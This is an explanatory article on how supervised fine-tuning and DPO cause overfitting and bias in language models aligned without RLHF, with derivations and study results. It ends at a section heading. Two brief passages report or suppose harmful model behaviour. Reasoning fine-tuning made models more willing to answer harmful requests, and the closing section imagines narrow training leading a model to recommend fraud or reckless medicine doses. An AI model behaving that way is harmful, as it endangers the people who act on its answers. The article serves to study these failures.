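# Overfitting and bias in language models aligned without reinforcement learning from human feedback

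## What alignment without RLHF is, and what overfitting and bias mean here

Developers first train a large language model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The result is called a base model. Alignment, in the practical sense, is the further training that turns this text predictor into an assistant whose answers people find useful and acceptable. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. RLHF is laborious, and many developers now leave it out. Instead, they train the model to imitate example answers or train it directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and some add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

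Alignment without RLHF relies heavily on fixed datasets of answers. A model may fit such a dataset so closely that it does worse on anything else, which is called overfitting. It may also learn or amplify a slant in the dataset, which is one of the things researchers mean by bias. RLHF does not automatically avoid either problem, because it also starts from a dataset of human judgements. To tell which problems come from omitting RLHF, one needs to know fairly exactly what RLHF contributes.

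### One prompt through each kind of training

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "Summarize this text in three sentences" and pastes in an article about daylight saving time. A base model would probably just continue the article instead of summarizing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes a real example of this behaviour. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

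Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the missing pattern by example. Somebody writes a good three-sentence summary, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that summary after that prompt. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

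Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable weights $\theta$, $y_{<i}$ is the answer's earlier tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Prompt tokens add nothing to the loss. Giving probability to a different but equally good summary does not lower the loss, because the formula does not measure quality.

People once wrote most such examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, holds nearly 2.27 million examples, and most of the answers came from other language models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

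Choosing between two summaries is easier than writing a good one, so the next kind of data is the preference pair. One summary of the daylight saving article keeps to three sentences and gets the wartime origin right. The other runs to five. A rater marks the three-sentence version as better. To make such choices usable in training, most methods borrow the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the scores alone determine how probable each choice is:

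$$P(\text{rater prefers }y_1\text{ to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the difference between two scores, so equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

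With RLHF, developers use the pairs to train a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, which estimates the hidden scores. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The finished reward model can score a summary that no rater has ever seen, and reinforcement learning makes use of that. The language model writes fresh summaries, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. Training maximizes an objective with two terms, averaged over the prompts:

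$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures the drift, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

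InstructGPT was trained this way, with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for the reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective as RLHF and uses algebra to remove the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method, and Lambert writes out the intermediate steps of the derivation.

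Take a single prompt and suppose for the moment that the reward $r$ is known. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization. The task is now to find the model $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this expression is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and a version of the reference model reweighted by reward. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible model is therefore the reweighted reference model:

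$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible summary by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. If one summary's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its relative odds rise 2.7-fold when β is 0.1, but only by about a tenth when β is 1. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the formula impractical to use directly.

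The way round this is to solve the equation for the reward. With $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the probability of an answer under the best model divided by its probability under the reference model, the result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both summaries answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the formula looks only at the gap between the scores. The term cancels. What is left expresses the rater's choice through the probabilities of two language models. It remains to put the model in training in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, which turns the ratio $\rho^*$ into $\rho_\theta$, and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

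$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the three-sentence summary a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Suppose training doubles the probability of that summary and halves the probability of the five-sentence one. With β at 0.1, the predicted chance rises only to 53%. A prediction of 90% requires the ratio between the two probabilities to grow about 3.5 billion-fold. Small changes per token can produce that growth, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If each summary has 60 tokens, it is enough for every token of the three-sentence summary to become about 20% more probable and every token of the five-sentence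 one about 17% less.

The training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Unlike RLHF, DPO uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. It also doesn't sample new answers during training, which only recalculates the probabilities of the two summaries already in the dataset. These changes save a lot of computation, and Lambert notes that developers can also calculate the reference model's probabilities in advance.

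DPO keeps other parts of RLHF: it needs preference pairs, assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and uses a frozen starting model as its reference. The match with RLHF applies to the ideal solution, though. With a finite set of pairs, the KL constraint can fail, and Lambert reports that DPO has performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

The original outline of DPO also assumes that the reference model wrote both answers in each pair. In practice, developers like to reuse public datasets of other models' answers. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, which narrows the mismatch between that model and the reference model.

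### Where the line around RLHF runs

Sources classify DPO inconsistently. Rafailov and colleagues present it as a method free of reinforcement learning, while *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces it as "a reinforcement learning technique". Lambert treats direct methods as one of the optimization stages in using RLHF, which is reasonable if "RLHF" refers to the objective. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines DPO by the absence of a training loop built on a reward model.

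Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, show that even SFT fits the reinforcement-learning formula if the reward is zero for every answer except the one in the dataset, so the mathematics alone does not separate the two. They still distinguish them in practice, because SFT learns from answers somebody supplies and reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates.

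From here on, RLHF refers only to the procedure of training a reward model on human preferences and then using that model to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. This excludes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because its reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

| Method | Training signal | Separate reward model | Fresh answers during training |
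|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | No | No |
| DPO | Fixed preference pairs | No | No |
| Online DPO | Pairs built from the model's current answers | Sometimes | Yes |
| RLVR | Automatic checks | No | Yes |
| RLHF | Scores from a reward model | Yes | Yes |

Online DPO is hard to classify. It keeps the DPO loss but applies it to answers the model has just written, after a reward model or another language model has picked the better and the worse. This restores half of what DPO leaves out, and that half may matter a good deal. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, applied each variant to the same SFT model with 8 billion parameters. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the SFT model scored 80.2, ordinary DPO 80.0 and online DPO 86.1. The comparison is not clean, because the recipes also used different judges and sources of answers.

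Olmo 3 shows why the definition needs stating. Its developers trained it with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards. None of these stages was RLHF. However, about a fifth of the reinforcement-learning prompts for Olmo 3 Think were general chat, where no program can check the answer, so a second language model scored each answer from 0 to 1. This judge was a general-purpose model following written instructions, and Ettinger and colleagues did not train it on preference pairs to serve as a reward model. Olmo 3 therefore still counts as a model without RLHF under the narrow definition, though human preferences may influence it indirectly through the judge.

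### Recipes in current open models

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that developers who publish their training procedures widely use these methods. Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss public institutions, goes through SFT, RLVR and then preference training. For preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model gets only online DPO, while the 70-billion-parameter model gets ordinary DPO first because online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers. A brief final stage trains the smaller model to follow a published charter of values.

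*Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from Mistral, describes an instruct version made by SFT followed by online DPO. For each prompt, the model writes two new answers and a reward model ranks them, but the DPO loss replaces the reinforcement-learning step. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs, after an in-house reward model had scored the writing samples. Some developers stop earlier. Ettinger and colleagues point to OpenThoughts3 and S1, two open reasoning projects that used only SFT, and to SmolLM, which used SFT and DPO.

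RLHF is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, keeps reinforcement learning against a reward model for open-ended requests. The stated reason is that the training signal should act on the model's own answers and not on a fixed dataset. Much less is known about the strongest proprietary models, since their developers do not publish recipes in comparable detail.

The word "preference" can also mislead in these recipes, because often no person has expressed one. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from a related model with 0.6 billion, so the label records which model wrote the answer. For the offline pairs of Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues collected answers from 24 models, had another model grade them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Any bias in such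 pairs would come from the models that wrote or graded the answers.

Several developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 checkpoints because they let researchers follow a change through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning one stage at a time. With only the finished model, it is very hard to tell which stage introduced a fault.

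### Overfitting

A model overfits when it adapts to its particular training examples at the expense of examples it has not seen. The usual sign is that training loss keeps falling while loss on held-out data starts to rise. In alignment, "overfitting" refers to several different faults.

The simplest form of overfitting is memorizing answers. After training on one summary of the daylight saving article enough times, a model may reproduce the summary's phrasing, order of points, and even mistakes, and do worse on other articles. Xiao and Zhu warn that extensive SFT can cause this or make the model forget things it knew, and they list early stopping and a smaller learning rate among the remedies.

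A model trained on preference pairs can also fit noise in the labels. Raters misclick and disagree about close calls, and one of them may have chosen the five-sentence summary for no reason that anyone else would share. A model that adjusts its probabilities until it reproduces every such label has learned the raters' mistakes and individual quirks.

Over-optimization is the form of overfitting least like the textbook kind. The training objective keeps improving while the answers get worse, because the objective only approximates what people want. With RLHF, the reward model's scores rise while people rate the answers lower. With DPO, the model gets better at separating preferred from rejected answers while the text it writes gets worse. A held-out set of pairs from the same source may not reveal this, since it shares the objective's flaws as a measure of what people want.

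Held-out loss can also get worse while the answers get better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models overfitted after one epoch (one full pass over the data), as judged by held-out loss, but that further epochs improved the ratings people gave. A rising held-out loss is therefore weak evidence of worse answers unless someone has also looked at the answers.

These problems also occur with RLHF, where reward models overfit too. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained for only one epoch, or 94 steps, because such models overfit beyond that point. Its held-out loss was lowest at step 80. For DPO, Ettinger and colleagues report that early stopping is important for good results.

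### Bias

Researchers use "bias" in at least three senses, and a method that reduces one kind may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people of different groups. For example, a model may treat the nurse in a story as a woman and the surgeon as a man when the text doesn't specify their genders. RLHF does not reliably reduce this bias. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social stereotyping.

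A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement, and it need not involve any social group. The term comes from the psychology of human decisions. For example, someone who prefers one of two phone contracts should not switch to the other because a third, plainly worse contract is added. People do this, and language models can too.

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the thing it should measure. Unlike noise, it does not shrink as more data of the same kind is collected. A larger dataset averages out raters' random misclicks, but if raters reliably favour the longer of two summaries regardless of quality, a model trained on more of their ratings only learns the preference for length more firmly. The choice of raters can also introduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their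 contractors and researchers.

One dataset can contain more than one kind of bias. Suppose raters tend to mark down summaries written in a regional dialect, even when they are as good as the rest. Their labels are then statistically biased estimates of quality, and a model that learns from them may treat speakers of that dialect worse, which is social bias.

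## How supervised fine-tuning overfits to example answers

An SFT dataset usually holds one answer per prompt, and the loss doesn't reward other good answers. It also weights every token of that answer equally. In a summary, a few tokens carry the facts, while most are phrasing, connecting words and punctuation, so a model can lower its loss considerably by learning the style of the answers. A test on similar prompts may not show whether the model has also learned to summarize.

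During SFT, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, but when it answers a user, it continues from tokens it wrote itself. Jiang and colleagues compare SFT to behaviour cloning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions. An early mistake can lead to a situation the examples never covered, where further mistakes are more likely.

Learning a format is not a fault in itself. *LIMA* (2023) describes a dataset of 1,000 widely varied prompts with answers that share the style of a helpful assistant. Its "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small dataset is enough, and SFT is meant to teach the style of the answers.

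Models can learn from SFT to write phrases such as "Let me recheck" without learning to check their work. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that varied the proportion of training examples in which a wrong answer was corrected. Whatever the proportion, the trained models corrected only 3–5% of their wrong answers.

### A reward that grows as the answer becomes less likely

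In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat SFT as reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact copy of the example answer. They calculate how large that reward is and attribute some of the overfitting to its size.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, and the update is the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over those samples. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes an answer more probable, and the reward $r$ sets how strongly to move that way. SFT draws no samples, but an average over samples can express its update too. With $y^*$ for the example answer,

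$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for an exact copy of the example and 0 otherwise. A sample matches the example with probability $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, and dividing by the same probability cancels this factor, which leaves the SFT update on the left. The fraction takes the place of the reward. If the model gives the example a probability of one in a hundred, the implied reward for copying it is 100, and if the probability is one in a million, the implied reward is a million. Wu and colleagues argue that such a reward makes updates unstable and pulls the model towards rare exact matches at the expense of anything more general.

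The identity is exact, but it does not prove instability. An answer with a reward of a million would turn up once in a million samples, so its rarity would cancel its large reward, and SFT never samples anyway. Part of the argument still holds, and it is easier to see with single tokens. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the example's next token. SFT raises the model's raw score for that token with strength $1-p$, so it has the strongest effect on the tokens that the model gave the lowest probability. Some of these tokens will be important steps in the reasoning, while others only reflect how one writer phrased the answer.

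The remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sg}(p_i)\,\log p_i\right],\qquad p_i=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

The marker $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The push on each token is now $p(1-p)$. It barely changes for a token with a probability of 90%, from 0.10 to 0.09, but drops from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 1%. DFT therefore does little to raise the probability of tokens that the model rates as very unlikely.

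Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked maths problems and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks. All five models improved more with DFT than with SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. SFT sometimes lowered accuracy on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.7% before training, 2.5% after SFT and 8.6% after DFT. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter coding model went from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and to 67.7% with DFT.

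Ordinary SFT raised the probability of tokens across the training answers, especially the least likely ones. DFT raised some and lowered others, and the tokens it left least likely were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". This fits the idea that SFT strongly trains models to reproduce incidental phrasing, though it doesn't show that the phrasing caused the poor scores.

Facts that the model does not know start with a low probability, so DFT's formula gives them little weight and the model barely learns them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, SFT improved accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT reduced it to 30.1%. Jiang and colleagues list other remedies that avoid this weighting, including GEM, which adds a term that rewards varied outputs, and Token Cleaning, which removes uninformative tokens from the training signal.

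### The card game and the street directions

The best-known evidence that SFT overfits comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that takes text and images, on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to combine their values into 24, using each exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. With two aces, a 2 and a jack, (10 + 2) × (1 + 1) is a solution under the training rule. Under the new rule, the same combination becomes (11 + 2) × (1 + 1), which is 26, so the model needs something like (11 + 1) × 2 × 1.

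In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also tested the model on new images under the same rules. In the card task, they trained it on black suits and tested it on red ones. In the navigation task, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes in other cities.

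In each test, SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint, which had already received some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. A program checked each answer, assigned the reward, and let the model try again.

| Test on changed conditions | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
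| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The two rows on new directions give the share of correct steps, and the others give the share of problems solved. SFT made the model worse in every row, and much worse when the names of the directions changed. The gains from reinforcement learning are less uniform. With new card values they are only about three points, and they depend on the retries. In a separate comparison on the text version, training with one attempt per problem gained about half a point, and training with ten attempts gained six.

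The paper's findings about SFT are also more qualified than its title. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the card game without SFT first, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score. The model needed some SFT to learn the answer format, but too much was also a problem. A model that began reinforcement learning from an over-trained SFT checkpoint kept applying the training rule. In any pipeline that begins with SFT, including RLHF, later stages may therefore not undo overfitting from SFT.

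### Overfitting to instructions that never change

A wrong answer under new rules can mean that the model has lost the ability to do the task, or that it is still doing the task well but under the old rules. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell these cases apart, using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

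For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues trained models on 3,981 examples of single moves, always with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". Some test prompts renamed the commands, using 1 for up and 2 for down, for example. A Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the original commands but none with the new ones. The researchers also built what they call fake environments, in which the prompt gives the new names but the scoring accepts only the old ones. The same model succeeded 93% of the time in these environments.

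So the model could still read the board and find a good move. It had overfitted to the instructions, which were identical in every training example, so ignoring them had never hurt its performance in training. A Llama model behaved the same way in both games. The Qwen model was an exception in the card game, where it kept some ability to follow new values and almost never succeeded in the fake environment.

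If unchanging instructions are the cause, varying them should help. Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT loss but drew four random words for each training example and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. The Qwen model then solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles with command names it had never seen, and its success rate in the fake environment fell to zero.

Varied instructions did not make the model better at harder puzzles. On a larger board with two boxes, it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 19% without the variation. To improve on harder puzzles, it needed examples with the reasoning written out before each answer. With both varied instructions and written reasoning, it reached 40% on the hard puzzles and at least 97% with renamed commands. Reinforcement learning reached 10% on the hard puzzles and 55–76% with renamed commands. The card game gave similar results,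 except that reinforcement learning did better for the Llama model when the game used five cards instead of four.

This is strong evidence about what caused the failure Chu and colleagues reported. It is weaker evidence that SFT can work without reinforcement learning, because the written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after it had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also sometimes poor. In Sokoban, the Llama baseline solved only 43% of puzzles even under the training conditions.

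### Repeating the same examples

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that training repeatedly on the same few examples can produce much better models, even though it overfits by the usual measure. Their examples were long pieces of written reasoning from the dataset behind Olmo 3. They fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how many examples and epochs made up that total.

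The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model averaged 17% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions when fine-tuned for one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% when fine-tuned for 32 passes over 1,600 examples. After the 32 passes, the model predicted essentially every token of its training answers correctly, and its loss on held-out examples had risen substantially. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the setup did not favour repetition. InstructGPT showed a milder version of this pattern, with better human ratings after its held-out loss had begun to rise.

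Much of the gain seems to come from format. The model finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer has no result to mark. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct reasoning, and sometimes better. They suggest that the wrong answers may have come from harder problems. Another possible explanation is that the examples mainly teach the model how to lay out and conclude a long argument, which would fit the hypothesis in *LIMA*.

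Repetition helps only up to a point, which depends on the model. The Olmo model levelled off once it had memorized its training answers. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller, peaked at 29% after eight passes and then fell to 12% after 128. At that size, memorizing the answers hurt performance, as overfitting normally does. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend watching accuracy on the training tokens and stopping when it approaches 100%, which is roughly the opposite of the textbook advice to stop when held-out loss rises. They can't yet explain why reasoning improves as models memorize their training answers.

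### Training length, data quality and the model itself

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, varied three things that earlier comparisons had often left fixed. Their main dataset had 20,480 maths problems with long written reasoning from a larger model, filtered to keep only correct answers. They tested the trained models on maths and on three areas the dataset did not cover: programming, science and following instructions.

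SFT can appear to harm generalization if training stops too early. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but its other scores had improved little or become worse. When Ren and colleagues trained it for eight epochs, scores on several of the other tests dropped early on, recovered, and ended above where they began. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and science from 44.1% to 63.3%. The model's answers became much longer while performance was poor and shortened as it recovered.

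Ren and colleagues also tested the effects of repetition and variety separately. With 640 updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave better results on most tests than one pass over 20,000, in line with the results of Kopiczko and colleagues. On the science questions, eight passes over the smaller set scored 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over the larger set. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples, with larger batches, scored 63.3%. A wide range of examples is therefore useful, provided training repeats each one often enough.

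Textbook overfitting took quite aggressive training to produce. Sixteen epochs did no general harm when the learning rate decreased during training. Doubling the learning rate and holding it constant for sixteen epochs lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics, and the answers began to get longer again.

The quality of the answers made a large difference even when the questions stayed the same. Ren and colleagues compared short, clean solutions written by a model with human-written ones from NuminaMath, many of which skip steps. Fine-tuning on the clean solutions raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on a standard maths test from 77.8% to 82.4%, while fine-tuning on the NuminaMath solutions lowered it to 74.8%. The NuminaMath solutions also lowered its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Wu and colleagues used data from the same collection for their main experiments on DFT, so some of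 what DFT corrects may be a fault in the example answers rather than in the SFT loss.

Training on examples from a narrow subject can still improve a model's performance in other subjects. Ren and colleagues made another dataset from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game of Chu and colleagues, with long reasoning that included trial, error and checking. Training on it raised Qwen3-14B-Base to 91.5% on the maths test and also improved its programming and science scores. The habit of trying something, checking it and going back presumably carried over, since the game contains little mathematics beyond arithmetic.

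The benefit depended on the model. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes on the main dataset. The largest improved broadly. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved slightly or got worse on every test, and was still writing very long answers at the end of training. It seems to have copied the length of the examples without the reasoning that justified it. Size alone does not explain the differences. InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model from another family, gained less than one point on the maths test from training on Countdown, which Ren and colleagues attribute to weaker knowledge from pretraining.

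SFT outperformed reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests when both methods used the same questions and the same number of updates. The comparison did not control for total computation, and the SFT examples came from a stronger model, so the result mainly shows that the ranking reported by Chu and colleagues does not always hold. Training on long reasoning improved the models' reasoning but also made them more willing to answer harmful requests.

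### When SFT gets as much data as reinforcement learning

Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning usually give both methods the same prompts, but reinforcement learning trains on several generated answers to each prompt, whereas SFT normally trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, investigated how much of the difference in results this explains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and measured its average score on five maths benchmarks and on twelve other reasoning tasks, which included science, planning and questions in several languages.

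Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, Hou and colleagues first used one correct answer per prompt, taken either from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had just trained with reinforcement learning. With either dataset, SFT roughly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but scored lower on the other tasks. Answers from the retrained copy worked better than those from the larger Qwen3-14B, probably because they are closer to what the model in training would write itself, so it has less unfamiliar phrasing to learn. A mixture with 30% of the answers from Qwen3-14B did better than either source alone.

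Next they increased the number of answers per prompt, matching a different aspect of reinforcement learning each time.

| What SFT and reinforcement learning had in common | Examples for SFT | SFT on the other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | About 15,000 | Clearly behind reinforcement learning |
| Prompts solved at least once | About 10,000 | Behind, but better than with all prompts |
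| Number of correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly behind |
| Number of answers, right or wrong | About 138,000 | Level or slightly ahead |

SFT generalized better than reinforcement learning with the largest dataset and a mixture of 90% from the retrained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B. That dataset included about 98,000 answers with wrong results. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers helped because they contain correct intermediate steps.

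To find out what the extra answers added, the researchers had a language model label the solution methods in each answer, which produced a list of 138 methods. A few were very common and most were rare. In larger datasets, more of the rare methods appeared often enough for a model to learn them. Models trained on these datasets used those methods more, and successfully, on tasks outside mathematics. This addresses the basic weakness of having one answer per prompt, which is that a single solution cannot show a model which of its parts are essential. Eight different solutions give the model a better chance of learning this.

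Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem about a very simplified model with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, reached by different methods, and one method dominates the SFT data. On a test that requires a particular method, SFT almost always succeeds if that method's share of the data is at least $1/\log K$. If the share is no more than $1/K$, SFT gives the correct answer a probability of at most $1/2$. Reinforcement learning learns all $K$ methods equally. But the theorem's assumptions favor reinforcement learning, because the simplified model already associates every method with its answer and the prompts contain cues for each method equally often. Real models can fail to discover a rare method, and reinforcement learning then has no examples of it to reward.

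The experiments show that SFT can generalize very well from the right data, but nine-tenths of the best mixture came from the model that reinforcement learning had already improved. A developer who wants to avoid reinforcement learning altogether could not have made that mixture. The scores on individual tasks also call for some caution. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt, far below chance. It had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored. At least some of the apparent poor reasoning in such comparisons may be another case of overfitting to a format.

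### What this says about RLHF

The reinforcement learning in these experiments was essentially RLVR, not RLHF. RLHF also trains on newly generated answers, so it may also benefit from seeing many attempts at one prompt. But the rule that the cards must make 24 applies to any answer, however unusual, whereas a reward model can misjudge an unusual summary and reinforce the mistake. The results of Chu and colleagues therefore do not show how much generalization an assistant loses when its training omits RLHF. Measuring that would require comparing RLHF with SFT on open-ended requests, using a learned reward and SFT data as varied as the answers that RLHF generates.

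## How narrow training data damages behaviour on other tasks

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour on tasks outside that dataset. For example, an assistant fine-tuned on thousands of answers about tax law may write worse programs or agree to dangerous requests that it used to refuse. This is forgetting, the weakening of abilities and habits that the model already had. If many of the tax answers contained bad advice, the assistant may also begin to recommend fraud or reckless doses of medicine when asked about subjects other than tax. This is spill-over, in which the model applies what it learned from the tax answers too widely.

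### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

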